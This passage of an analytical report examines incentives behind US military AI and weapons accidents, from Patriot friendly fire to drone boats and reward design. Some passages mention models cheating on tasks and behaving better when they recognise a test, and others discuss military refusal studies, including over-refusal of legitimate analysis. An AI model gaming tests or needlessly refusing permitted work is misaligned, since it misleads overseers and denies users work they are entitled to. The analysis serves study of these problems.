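| Programme office and developers | Hits on targets, within schedule and budget | They left known identification faults for later | Tests had shown that the computer misclassified aircraft |
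| Army personnel managers | Regular rotation of soldiers | Inexperienced people filled key posts | Research had shown that automation can require more skill |
| The crew that shot down the Tornado | To protect ground troops and survive | They fired before the track could change | They had learned little about false alarms |
| Commanders after the first shootdown | A second look, with the battery still ready to fight | Their improvised standby made an ordinary order dangerous | They knew that Patriot had just shot down a friendly jet |

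### Did the accidents begin in the contracts?

Ding argues that accidents like these begin in contracts and software design, often more than a decade before anyone fires. The Pentagon has traditionally bought software by the waterfall method. Officials write down all the requirements, a contractor designs and builds to them, and ordinary crews try the product near the end, when it is expensive to change. Ding cites a study of military aviation which found that 70 to 90% of the decisions that affected safety were made in the earliest stage of design.

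On this theory, hearing from users late causes accidents because designers who don't know how crews work under stress produce confusing displays and fail to foresee how people will use the system. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to stop a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, because a timing error in the software grew the longer the computer ran. Specialists had already written a fix, but they didn't expect crews to leave the computer on for so long, an assumption the crews could have corrected, so they gave the fix low priority.

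Users sometimes report a fault too late for it to be fixed. Hawley told Ding that an early Patriot control panel was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army had already spent the money, so it gave the panel to soldiers anyway. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley blames the way programme offices measure themselves, mainly by schedule and funding, which rarely leaves time or money for redesign.

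Ding presents this as an alternative to the theories of normal accidents and high-reliability organisations, which he thinks focus too much on the forces that operate a weapon after delivery. The faults in friend-or-foe identification are good evidence for his view, because they were already known, unlike the surprise interactions Perrow described, and the crews could not have repaired them by being more careful. A researcher who had studied the Vincennes incident told Ding that even the reassigned track number, which some accounts treat as a freak event, was a well-established type of risk.

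The F/A-18 shootdown fits Perrow's theory of normal accidents better. A false track, an improvised standby and an ambiguous order combined in a way nobody had planned, and the launcher fired before anyone could resolve the confusion. Ding accepts that the false track fits the theory, but points out that such tracks played no part in the other two encounters.

His case against the high-reliability explanation is weaker. He says better crews would have had too little time and information to overrule Patriot. But if the British inquiry is right about the Tornado, the crew only needed to wait, and a crew that had practised with false alarms might have done so. Hawley thinks Patriot units lacked the habits of high-reliability organisations in 2003 and still lacked them in 2017.

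Jaffe's story also fits Ding's theory less well than it first appears. Someone with combat experience spoke up early enough to change the design, but managers at RCA refused because the customer hadn't asked for a change. Listening to users sooner would not have helped unless someone had to act on what they said. A contract that made the display subject to approval by the Navy's operators might have helped more than extra meetings.

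Nearly all the evidence comes from accidents, which is the larger problem here, as it is with Rasmussen's model of drift. Ding examines three sets of accidents. The third is the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain, whose crew had trouble with touch-screen steering. Contractors built all three systems by the waterfall method, but the Pentagon bought most of its software that way, including software that has never been involved in an accident. Ding's only contrasting case is the planning software for the 2021 Kabul airlift.

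The records also aren't enough to divide the blame precisely, because the full Defense Science Board report is classified and the public summary says there was often too little data to establish the exact causes. The theories may be compatible. Hawley uses all three in the same report, and Ding agrees that poor design can make a weapon so complex and fast that its crew can't control it.

### What carries over to machine learning

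Programmers wrote the rules in Aegis and Patriot by hand, so British investigators could identify the criteria that the Tornado had met and say that they were too broad. A model that learns from examples has no such list of rules, so it is harder to find out why it mistook a jet for a missile. Retraining it to correct one mistake can also introduce others. But a well-trained model might have made fewer mistakes, since jets and ballistic missiles fly very differently. Hawley lists more artificial intelligence among the technical fixes that Patriot's developers pursued while the crews' problems went unsolved.

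Other factors in the two cases had little to do with how the software worked. A Patriot with a trained model would still have operated among far more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles over Iraq. Both weapons were also used outside the conditions that suited them best. The Army applied rules from a nuclear defence system in crowded airspace. The Navy sent Aegis, whose main strength was its long range, into a narrow strait beside an airport, where Crowe conceded that it lost much of its advantage. The contractor for a tank-hunting drone could also refuse an engineer's request for more pictures of tractors for the reason RCA gave Jaffe, that the customer hadn't asked.

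## What are the people who buy and build AI weapons rewarded for?

RCA's managers could refuse Jaffe's indicator without losing anything, because the Navy was paying for a system that met its contract. Programme managers, large contractors and start-ups working on AI weapons can all gain from leaving a fault undiscovered, even though the Pentagon doesn't pay anyone to make the weapons dangerous.

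### Programme managers

Programme managers often leave before anyone uses their weapon in combat. In 2008, GAO looked at 39 major programmes begun since 2001 and found that managers had stayed about 17 months on average, less than half the time Pentagon policy required. The figure is old, but a manager who expects to leave early has less reason to delay a programme for safety. If a manager spent three months finding out why a drone's software confuses tractors with tanks, the delay would count against that manager this year, while the accident it prevented might have happened two managers later.

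Budget deadlines also reward managers for spending quickly. Programmes generally have two years to commit research money and three years to commit procurement money, after which they lose whatever is left. Budget officials can also take money from programmes that spend slowly, so a manager who pauses to investigate a fault may seem to need less money. The economists Jeffrey Liebman and Neale Mahoney found in 2017 that federal agencies spent 4.9 times as much on contracts in the last week of the financial year as in an average week during the rest of it. Computing projects bought at the end of the year had substantially lower quality ratings. The study covered the whole government and didn't measure safety, but the V-22's manager blamed a funding deadline for the tests that the programme skipped.

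Congress sets these time limits for a good reason, to keep control of spending. They conflict with safety mainly when a fault turns up late in the budget year and the manager can't carry the money over while engineers fix it.

### Large contractors

The Pentagon often reimburses a large contractor's costs on a development project and adds a fee, part of which can depend on performance. In a 2005 audit, the GAO estimated that the Pentagon had paid $8 billion in these award fees regardless of how the programmes turned out. The median contractor received 90% of the fee available. If a late and faulty weapon earns nearly the full fee, the fee does little to encourage safety or speed.

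A big contractor usually makes most of its money on a programme from production and the decades of maintenance and upgrades that follow. It therefore has a strong reason to fix any fault that could get the programme cancelled, but little reason to look for faults the contract doesn't mention.

Buyers of AI may not know what to put in the contract. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 purchases at four federal agencies, including four purchases at the Pentagon. Officials had trouble getting data scientists and software engineers to help them define requirements and judge bids. Sometimes a company offered AI that nobody had asked for. The government's property agency, for example, bought maintenance-tracking software and got a chatbot with it. Buying AI this way is quick, but a contract without terms on AI may leave the agency unprotected if the model becomes less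 reliable over time.

The Pentagon also had no policy requiring staff to collect lessons from AI purchases, so staff writing a new contract might never learn of a good testing clause in an earlier one. The Pentagon agreed to change this. GAO chose the 13 cases for variety, so they don't show how common these problems are.

### Start-ups

A venture-funded arms company depends on investors who expect it to grow quickly. Saronic, which makes drone boats, was valued at $4 billion in a 2025 funding round. David Jeans of Reuters reported that federal records showed at least $20 million from prototype agreements and that the company had not yet announced a major contract. Investors were paying mostly for contracts they expected it to win. A successful demonstration can be worth far more to such a company than the fee for giving it.

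Suppose a start-up has six weeks before a demonstration in which its drone will fly five times. A fault makes the drone attack the wrong object on one flight in 200. Fixing it would take all six weeks, and it has only about a 2.5% chance of appearing in the demonstration. If the engineers could instead use the time to add a feature that makes a contract ten percentage points more likely, the company would do better to add the feature. If an army later flew these drones 1,000 times a day, they would attack the wrong object about five times a day.

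A fatal accident could also ruin the company, so its founders have a long-term reason to care about the fault. But without a contract this year, the company may go out of business before any accident happens.

The Pentagon often hires newer companies through "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the normal federal purchasing rules. In July 2025 it gave four leading AI companies agreements worth up to $200 million each. GAO accepts that this flexibility attracts companies that would otherwise avoid government work, but has previously found that it risks reducing accountability and transparency.

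Buyers can make a start-up's reward depend on tests. The Cipher Brief reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon said it would order at least 500 hypersonic missiles a year from the start-up Castelion, but only once the missile had completed testing and validation. Castelion therefore has a reason to find faults early, at least those the tests can detect.

### Rewards in the Pentagon's AI strategy

Hegseth used a strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January to change the rewards for everyone working on military AI. The strategy set up seven "pace-setting projects". One develops AI agents to help with everything from planning a campaign to carrying out attacks, and another is meant to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Each of the seven has a single leader, who must show progress every month to the deputy secretary and the under secretary for research and engineering.

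The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the Pentagon's AI work, writes monthly reports on the seven projects that focus on how fast they deploy AI and on their "operational cycle time". Every service, combatant command and defence agency also had to pick at least three projects of its own to speed up, and the CDAO ranks this larger group by "speed and impact". Future funding is to depend "principally" on measures of how much people use a system and how much it helps the mission. The Pentagon's cost-assessment director reviews exercises that make no meaningful use of AI, and may recommend changes to their resources.

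The strategy also includes contract terms for AI companies, a 30-day target for fielding new models, and a board that can waive some testing rules. But the measures alone give people plenty of reason to hurry. Suppose that one of these projects is a tank-hunting drone that sometimes attacks tractors:

| Measure | What depends on it | Effect of the attacks on tractors |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment speed | Monthly reports to senior officials | None, unless someone halts deployment |
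| Operational cycle time | Monthly reports to senior officials | None, and skipping target checks could improve the score |
| Speed and impact | A project's rank among its rivals | Depends on what the CDAO counts as impact |
| Usage | Future funding | None at first, but usage falls if troops stop trusting the drone |
| Mission impact | Future funding | The score falls if someone records the tractors and counts them against the drone |
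| AI in exercises | The resources of the exercise | None |

A safety failure could show up in usage or mission impact, but it might not. None of the measures named in the strategy counts wrongful attacks or near misses. Hegseth left the details to the CDAO, so the office could add one that does.

Rewarding usage can also discourage caution. If a commander grounds the drones after a near miss, usage falls and the programme office could lose money, so the office has a reason to persuade the commander to keep flying. Low usage is also hard to interpret, because troops might avoid a drone for being dangerous, slow or awkward to carry.

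The CDAO also has duties that can conflict. It ranks projects by speed and, according to GAO, is responsible for overseeing Responsible AI. Until August 2025 it reported to the deputy secretary, but it now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, whose job under the strategy includes removing obstacles to deployment. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model is a reason to give easily measured work and hard-to-measure work to different people, but the Pentagon has given both to the CDAO.

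### The defenders' case

Supporters of the strategy can point to decades of evidence that the Pentagon is too slow. The Pentagon plans to spend more than $2.4 trillion on its costliest weapon programmes. In its 2026 review of those programmes, GAO wrote that earlier reforms meant to speed up delivery had left "a status quo of slow, linear development approaches". Army Secretary Dan Driscoll says in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026) that the biggest risk to national security is "not moving fast enough".

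Delay can also leave dangerous faults in place. Patriot's trouble identifying friendly aircraft appeared in tests in the early 1990s, and the battery still had it in 2003. An organisation that could update its software in weeks and whose leaders asked about progress every month might have fixed the problem before anyone died. The strategy calls for feedback from operators "within days not years", which would help with faults that operators can see.

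Defenders can also argue that a dangerous weapon is usually ineffective. Owen Daniels, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Military Times that responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI. If a drone hits a tractor instead of a tank, for example, an accurate measure of mission impact should fall.

This is partly right. Suppose an army sends out 100 drones with each of two versions of the software. The cautious version destroys 80 tanks and 1 tractor. The aggressive one destroys 85 tanks and 10 tractors. If mission impact means tanks destroyed, the aggressive version scores higher and gets the funding. A drone that hits a tractor adds nothing to the score, but the farmer's death subtracts nothing from it. Even a modest penalty would change the ranking, since the cautious version would score higher if the CDAO subtracted more than five-ninths of a tank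 for each tractor. But someone would have to count the tractors, and the programme office would have no reason to volunteer.

Measuring speed didn't guarantee that the projects would be on time, either. Hegseth gave the seven projects six months, until July, to hold their first demonstrations with users. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the Pentagon missed this deadline and had made no statement about the projects' status by mid-August. They agree with Hegseth that many of the old barriers were long overdue for removal, but argue that the Pentagon lacks the staff, policies and infrastructure to adopt AI widely. The missed deadline isn't evidence that the projects were unsafe. Managers may have refused to show systems that weren't ready, which would be a good sign, but outsiders can't tell without an explanation.

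Meanwhile, the Pentagon has asked for far more money for autonomous weapons. Its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops, tests and fields large numbers of drones, had $225 million in fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested about $55 billion, roughly 240 times as much, according to The Cipher Brief. Senator Joni Ernst, who chaired a hearing on the request in May, said the Pentagon was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace Directive 3000.09 was not designed for. Michael replied that policy would have to account for different levels of risk. Even a tenth of the request would give the group about 24 times its previous budget, and its managers would be under pressure to commit that money before it expired.

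### GAO's survey of ten projects

GAO's October 2026 report is the best public evidence on how Pentagon AI projects handle safety, though it is limited. GAO asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. The projects included tools that identify targets, process surveillance and help with tactical decisions. Four respondents said none of their project's requirements matched the six Responsible AI tenets, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Seven said someone would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment, and three didn't know.

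A project can be safe without requirements that match the tenets, and Czyz told KJZZ that some of the ten projects were at an early stage. But if the four projects don't address safety until testing, it may be too late to make changes, as it was with Patriot's oversensitive control panel.

Six respondents said that their offices had identified risks in using the system in operations, and four said theirs hadn't. Anyone who looks hard at a targeting system will usually find some risks, so the four didn't necessarily have safer projects. Their offices may not have looked for risks yet.

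Other results were better. All ten offices had taken at least one step to apply the governance tenet, and nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to do so.

Officials were describing their own projects, and GAO cautioned that ten cases can't show how common the problems are. The Pentagon had reported 378 AI projects by February 2026, and officials thought the real number was probably higher. The survey ran from June to August 2025, months before Hegseth issued his strategy, so the strategy can't have caused these gaps. It raised the rewards for speed in a department where some projects already had no matching safety requirements.

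GAO found a clearer problem at the CDAO, whose Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Officials said they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan were unfinished, according to Military Times. The department-wide Responsible AI council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials in four parts of the department said more collaboration could have helped with problems they had during that gap.

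The push for speed is only part of the explanation. The council stopped meeting before Hegseth took office, partly because its organisers were busy with other safety work, including guidance on managing AI risks across the government. But an office with only three of its ten posts filled has to drop some of its work, and nobody's funding depended on whether the council met, while the CDAO now has to report on deployment speed every month. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage, but had done neither by 22 October, KJZZ reports.

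### The Navy's drone boats

In July 2025, a drone boat stalled during a Navy test off California meant to show off the Pentagon's best autonomous boats. While officials tried to fix a software problem, another drone boat rammed its side, flew over the deck and crashed back into the water. Jeans, who obtained videos of the collision, reports that rival companies Saronic and BlackSea Technologies built the two boats. The collision appears to be the first prominent accident of its kind, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025).

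The collision involved no crew, but a few weeks earlier a BlackSea drone had suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized, throwing its captain into the water. Rescuers reached the captain, who declined medical attention.

A person with direct knowledge told Jeans that both accidents came from a mix of software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and external autonomy software. As with Patriot's friend-or-foe system, part of the problem was how components from different suppliers worked together.

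The programme was on a tight schedule. In 2023 the Pentagon had launched Replicator, a $1 billion effort to acquire thousands of drones, and it was due to announce the first systems the month after the collision. The Navy had committed at least $160 million to BlackSea, which was already building dozens of boats a month. In April the Navy's drone-boat office had publicly called a software demonstration "a major step forward".

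Even so, Jeans doesn't report that anyone skipped a check to meet a deadline, and a test is the right place for a boat to fail. The haste matters more after a failure. When a factory builds dozens of boats a month, each month spent looking for a fault can add dozens more that may need repair, which makes the fault more expensive to admit.

The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment on the accidents. A Pentagon spokesperson described the tests as part of a "competitive and iterative approach". After the collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied control software for some of the boats. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product, and nobody has publicly confirmed why the unit paused the contract. The Navy's drone-boat office also came under review after a series of setbacks.

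A company may therefore have lost a contract because of the accidents, which also added to the problems of the office that bought the boats. People in the programme had reason to fear a visible failure. But an error that shows up only in a computer log is much easier to ignore than a collision on video or a captain who had to be pulled out of the sea.

### The Army's battlefield network

The Army's new network, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), connects soldiers, vehicles, sensors and commanders. Some of its applications use AI, and the Army says the network lets units attack more targets in less time. Anduril, a venture-funded arms company, won a $100 million agreement to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and others. In the U.S. Army's *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award*, General James Rainey praised the agreement for its "shared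 purpose, speed, and trust". Eight weeks after the award, Anduril had a prototype working in a battlefield test.

On 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote that the Army should treat it as "very high risk". Any authorised user, whatever their clearance, could open every application and all the data, and the system kept no record of what users did. Some applications from outside companies had not gone through an Army security assessment. One had 25 serious vulnerabilities, and three others each had over 200 vulnerabilities that needed assessment, according to Stone (2025), in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*. Chiulli thought an enemy was likely to get in and stay undetected.

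This was a safety problem as well as a security one. Chiulli listed personnel among the things at risk. An enemy inside the network could learn where American troops were, and one who could alter the data might even change where friendly troops appeared on the map that commanders use to choose targets. Chiulli also blamed haste, describing "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without real oversight, Pomerleau reports in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

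Anduril's publicity from the same month shows that the demonstrations rewarded speed. In a live-fire exercise in Colorado, soldiers used the new system for 26 artillery missions alongside crews with older equipment. Anduril wrote that the team with older equipment struggled with delays while the other fired "in seconds". The gain in speed may well have been real, but artillery missions could not have revealed that the network kept no record of its users, because the lack of a record does not slow the guns.

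Anduril called the memo an "outdated snapshot" and said normal development had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Chiulli's superior, Leonel Garciga, told Stone that the Army had fixed many problems within days or weeks and that he thought only one application still had vulnerabilities. These replies are plausible, since programmers can often add missing access controls and logs quickly.

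Palantir's shares fell 7.5% on the day Reuters reported the memo, so investors can punish a security failure. But they reacted about a month after Chiulli wrote the internal memo, once journalists had obtained it. Lawmakers also put a provision in the final 2026 defence authorisation bill to withhold half of the network's funding until the Army provided more information, according to Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Seek To Fence Off Half Of NGC2 Funding*.

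The Army has since changed how it adds software. In Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026), Joe Welch, who runs the modernisation effort, says that every application now goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before soldiers use it. In recent testing, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically isolated it. The Army also reduced a conflict between security and ease of use. Soldiers had been typing long passwords in combat gloves inside moving vehicles, so commanders got the companies to design a single login with further protection behind it.

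In late July 2026 about 10,000 soldiers tried the network in the Mojave Desert. They liked seeing where everyone was, but hardware overheated, connections dropped and some applications didn't show all the data they needed. Some soldiers cooled the antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water, according to DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026). General Christopher LaNeve, the acting Army chief of staff, said the Army would walk away from anything that didn't live up to its advertising. That threat gives companies more reason to fix an overheating antenna, which soldiers notice, than a missing access control, which they are unlikely to notice.

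In June 2026 the Army chose Anduril to lead the network's common data layer, as part of a ten-year contract worth up to $20 billion. Lockheed Martin, which had been testing a rival version, became a supporting partner. The Army may reward companies that fix their mistakes quickly, or it may give little weight to security problems once a quickly built prototype has impressed commanders. The public record fits both explanations. Either way, other start-ups can see that Anduril won the lead role after showing a prototype quickly and fixing its security later.

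The Army declared the network ready for more units on the day the desert trial ended. Three weeks later, GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) called for better information on the network's schedule and cost. DefenseScoop's *GAO warns information gaps could hinder Army’s battlefield network modernization plans* reports that the Army hoped to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032, but had no detailed plan for which units would get the full system each year and no estimate of its lifetime cost. The Pentagon accepted the recommendations but said the Army had already drawn up a schedule of units by year.

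A detailed schedule can help safety because it lets the Army check whether each unit will have enough time to train its crews. Welch has said that the next units may get less time with the network up front than the two divisions that tested it.

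## Which goals reach the models through training?

Programmers could quickly add the access controls missing from the Army's network. Nobody can correct a trained model's aims so directly, because no programmer wrote them. Training software adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the model scores well, and the model develops habits that earn a high score, whether or not anyone wanted them.

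People shape the score a model is trained to improve when they choose and label the examples, decide how much each kind of mistake counts, and set the reward for practice runs. With language models, they also adjust which requests the model refuses. A hit rate, a deadline or a contract term can influence any of these choices.

### Labels and the weight of a mistake

A model that recognises tanks learns from pictures that people have labelled. Old strike records are an attractive source of labels because armed forces have so many. The Department of War strategy counts data from two decades of operations among America's main advantages in AI, and Ukraine has also gathered a great deal. But as Sullivan pointed out, analysts have reasons to record a doubtful strike as a success. If someone logged a wrecked tractor as an armoured vehicle, a model trained on the log will treat that as a correct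 answer. One unit's wish to look good can therefore affect software that another unit uses years later.

The weight of each mistake is harder to see than a wrong label. Suppose a contract sets a hit rate, so the trainer makes a missed tank count w times as much as a false alarm. Let p be the true probability that an object is a tank, and q the confidence that the model reports. A common training method pushes q towards the value that makes this penalty smallest:

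−wp log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

At the smallest value, wp/q equals (1 − p)/(1 − q), which gives:

**q = wp/(wp + 1 − p)**

If both mistakes count equally (w = 1), the model outputs the true probability. If a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, an object with a 20% chance of being a tank appears on the screen as 71%. An integrator who lets the drone attack only when the displayed probability is above 50% has set the limit at a true probability of about 9%.

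Weighting misses more heavily can be right, since a missed tank may kill people. But the trainer and the integrator work for different companies and may both allow for that harm, which would count it twice. The same distortion can appear when nobody chose a weight. If half the training pictures show tanks but only one vehicle in 100 in the valley is a tank, the effect is the same as w = 99, and the model gives a 50% chance to an object whose real chance of being a tank is 1%. Engineers can correct for this if they know how the trainer built the data and roughly what share of the vehicles in the valley are tanks.

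### A reward for hits alone

In reinforcement learning, software tries actions, usually in a simulator, and training strengthens the behaviour that earns reward. Suppose a drone has one warhead and enough fuel to inspect three objects, one after another. Each object is equally likely to look like a tank or like farm machinery. Those that look like tanks have a 90% chance of being tanks, and those that look like farm machinery have a 10% chance of being tanks. The programme office wants hits, so the simulator gives 1 point for hitting a tank and nothing for any other outcome.

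If the third object looks like a tractor, attacking it earns 0.1 points on average and flying home earns nothing, so the drone learns to attack it. Earlier in the flight, it skips the same object because a better target may turn up. This behavior earns the most reward, but no commander would order a drone to choose carefully until its fuel runs low and then attack whatever is in front of it.

| Reward in training | Tanks hit in 1,000 flights | Wrong objects hit |
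|---|---|---|
| 1 point for each tank | 800 | 200 |
| The same, minus 1 point for each wrong object | 788 | 88 |
| The same, minus 10 points for each wrong object | 0 | 0 |

With the one-point penalty, the drone attacks about 12 fewer tanks and about 112 fewer other objects. Any penalty between one-ninth of a point and nine points would have the same effect, so the trainer in this example doesn't need to decide exactly how to weigh a farmer's life against a tank. With a penalty of more than nine points, the drone never attacks anything. With real objects, the drone's confidence would take many more values, so the exact penalty would matter more. The penalty also helps only if the simulated valley contains tractors.

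### Dogfights without training rules, and with them

A well-known example comes from the 2020 AlphaDogfight trials, run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Eight teams' programs flew simulated F-16s against each other using only guns. The winning program, trained by reinforcement learning, came from Heron Systems, a small Maryland company. In the final event, it beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot in all five fights.

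Heron's program relied on head-on gun attacks, flying almost straight at its opponent and firing before the two aircraft passed. Air Force rules forbid pilots to do this in training because the jets could collide. Those rules did not apply in the trials, so the program could use a tactic that its human opponent had spent a career avoiding. The program also received the other aircraft's exact position at every moment, which no real sensor provides.

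A head-on attack isn't necessarily a mistake. The rules protect pilots during practice, and in war a commander might accept the risk of a collision, especially with a cheap drone. But the commander should make that decision, and in the trials it followed by default from the scoring system.

DARPA then moved the work to the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that software can fly it. The engineers now had to make the programs follow the same safety rules as human pilots in practice fights, including how close two aircraft may come. The aircraft's control system kept the programs within set limits, and safety pilots on board could take over.

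AI programs first flew the X-62A jet in December 2022. Over 21 test flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Early flights showed some differences from the simulations. In September 2023, the jet flew its first dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The dogfights began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes within 2,000 feet, at 1,200 miles per hour. DARPA said the safety pilots never had to take over during the dogfights, but it did not say which aircraft won.

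The X-62A is good evidence that engineers can change software quickly and still keep safety rules in it, but it had unusual advantages. A collision would have killed the programme's own pilots, so everyone involved had a strong reason to take the rules seriously. Engineers don't have that reason when the person at risk is a farmer under a drone's flight path. The jet also fired no live weapons and did not have to decide whether its opponent was an enemy. Its 21 flights are few, given that the space shuttle had flown safely 24 times before the Challenger disaster.

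### The right reward and the wrong lesson

A model can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes a simple case from a video game. Researchers rewarded a program for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program ignored it and still ran to the right-hand end. During training, going right had earned the same reward as getting the coin.

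The tank-hunting drone could fail in the same way. Suppose its trainers penalise attacks on tractors, but every simulated tank is parked beside trees and every tractor is in an open field. A drone that attacks warm vehicles beside trees will get a perfect score in training. Once deployed, it will also attack farmers who park their tractors beside trees.

CNAS distinguishes having the wrong goal from ordinary unreliability. Better sensors and faster processors usually help a system that makes random errors, but they may only help a system with the wrong goal find more of the wrong targets. The fault can also stay hidden during development, because the learned goal and the intended one lead to different actions only when conditions change. Conditions change constantly in war, and an enemy tries to change them. CNAS gives the example of a military system trained for tactical success that ignores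 escalation and so wins a skirmish in a way that widens the war. The paper adds that some models behave better when they appear to recognise a test, which makes good test results less reassuring.

For a narrow targeting model, the line between a wrong goal and poor recognition is less clear than CNAS suggests, since the drone hits the tractor either way. The distinction still helps engineers decide what to change. If a drone has learned to look for trees, training it on pictures of tanks in fields and tractors under trees will help, but more practice in the same simulator won't.

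The evidence in *Off Target* comes from games, laboratory experiments and commercial models, not from weapons. CNAS acknowledges that there has been little research into whether military settings make such failures more likely. It also says that decades of testing have worked reasonably well for conventional military software. That assessment is generous to the Pentagon, because tests found Patriot's identification faults years before 2003 and the Army sent it to war with those faults still present.

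### Refusals that protect people and refusals that don't

Large language models go through a further stage of training, in which developers reward helpful and harmless answers and train the model to decline dangerous requests. This makes sense for the general public. But CNAS points out that armed forces legitimately need to keep secrets, deceive enemies and use force selectively, and it is harder to train a model to help with these only when someone has authorised them.

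A refusal can protect a third party. If a model can't reliably tell a soldier from a civilian, a limit that stops it from choosing targets by itself protects the civilian. Other refusals protect nobody, such as when a model declines to summarize an intercepted message about a planned bombing because the message is violent. The intelligence analyst who asked for the summary wants to stop the bombing, and the refusal only wastes time. It helps to ask who would be hurt if the model complied, and whether refusing makes that person any safer.

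Two groups published studies in 2026 of how often models refuse military requests, with very different results. In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. No model refused more than 1.7% of them, but the refusals tended to be on important questions, such as when troops may attack. Two models apparently reacted to terms like "engage" and "hostile intent", although the questions were about following the rules.

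*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) found refusal rates between 26% and 98% in 31 public models. US Army veterans wrote the 221 realistic requests used in the main test. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet refused about 34% and returned nothing for another 13%, probably because of a separate filter. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused 95%. A model that the researchers' company had already tuned for military work refused 97%, almost the same share as the model it was built on.

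The two results are compatible because the tests measured different things. Johns and colleagues asked about rules, offered a choice of answers and removed violent material. The veterans picked requests they expected models to refuse. Neither test shows how often models refuse in ordinary headquarters work, and companies have released newer models since. FitzGerald and colleagues work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models and benefits if buyers think the public ones are unusable. But their requests came from people who had done the work, and the refusal rates are too high to dismiss.

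FitzGerald and colleagues argue that closed military models should aim for zero refusals. But their benchmark gives no credit for refusing an unlawful request, so a model that complied with every request would score perfectly. A reward that counts only hits has the same flaw. A better test would include both lawful and unlawful requests, and penalize refusing the lawful ones as well as complying with the unlawful ones.

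Wrong answers may also be a bigger problem than refusals. In the test by Johns and colleagues, the best models got about one question in 20 wrong, and the weakest almost one in five. An officer can see a refusal and ask someone else, but a confident error about the rules of engagement looks like a correct answer.

### "Any lawful use" within 30 days

The Pentagon has tried to deal with suppliers' restrictions on AI through its contracts. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. The argument for this is that Congress, the courts and commanders already decide what the military may do, so a software supplier shouldn't add its own rules. But a lawful use can still be unsafe if the model is bad at it.

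The same strategy directed the Pentagon's AI office to arrange for the latest models to reach users within 30 days of public release. This delivery target doesn't oblige units to switch. Newer models are often better, and an office that waits a year to approve each one will leave people using tools with known faults. CNAS notes that some later OpenAI and Anthropic models were more capable than earlier ones and misbehaved less. It also notes that two models from early 2025, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were more capable than their predecessors but especially prone to cheating on tasks.

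A new model is a poor candidate for fast approval because it replaces the old model instead of patching it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic can't update a Claude model like conventional software. It has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and cloud companies then test before anyone uses it in operations. What testers and users learned about the old model's weaknesses may not apply to the new one. A 30-day limit therefore restricts testing when people know least about the model.

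The strategy's two "primary" criteria for buying models are delivery within 30 days and objectivity, meaning truthful answers without ideological tuning. Safety is not a primary criterion, so companies that want the Pentagon's business have a reason to work on the other two first.

### The dispute with Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had Claude Gov, a set of versions made for national security work. The terms for this work were looser than those for the public. They allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance while these limits were in force.

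In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its limits, and the company agreed to drop most of them but not those two. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon six months to phase them out, and Hegseth announced the supply chain designation.

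Of the two limits, only the one on autonomous weapons concerns safety as defined here, because it is about mistakes. Mass surveillance is a deliberate use, and the objection to it is about privacy and rights. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous attacks reliably and that an error could have grave consequences. He told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from knowledge of how the models behave and fail, and offered to help it move to another supplier. The company also said it had never objected to a particular military operation.

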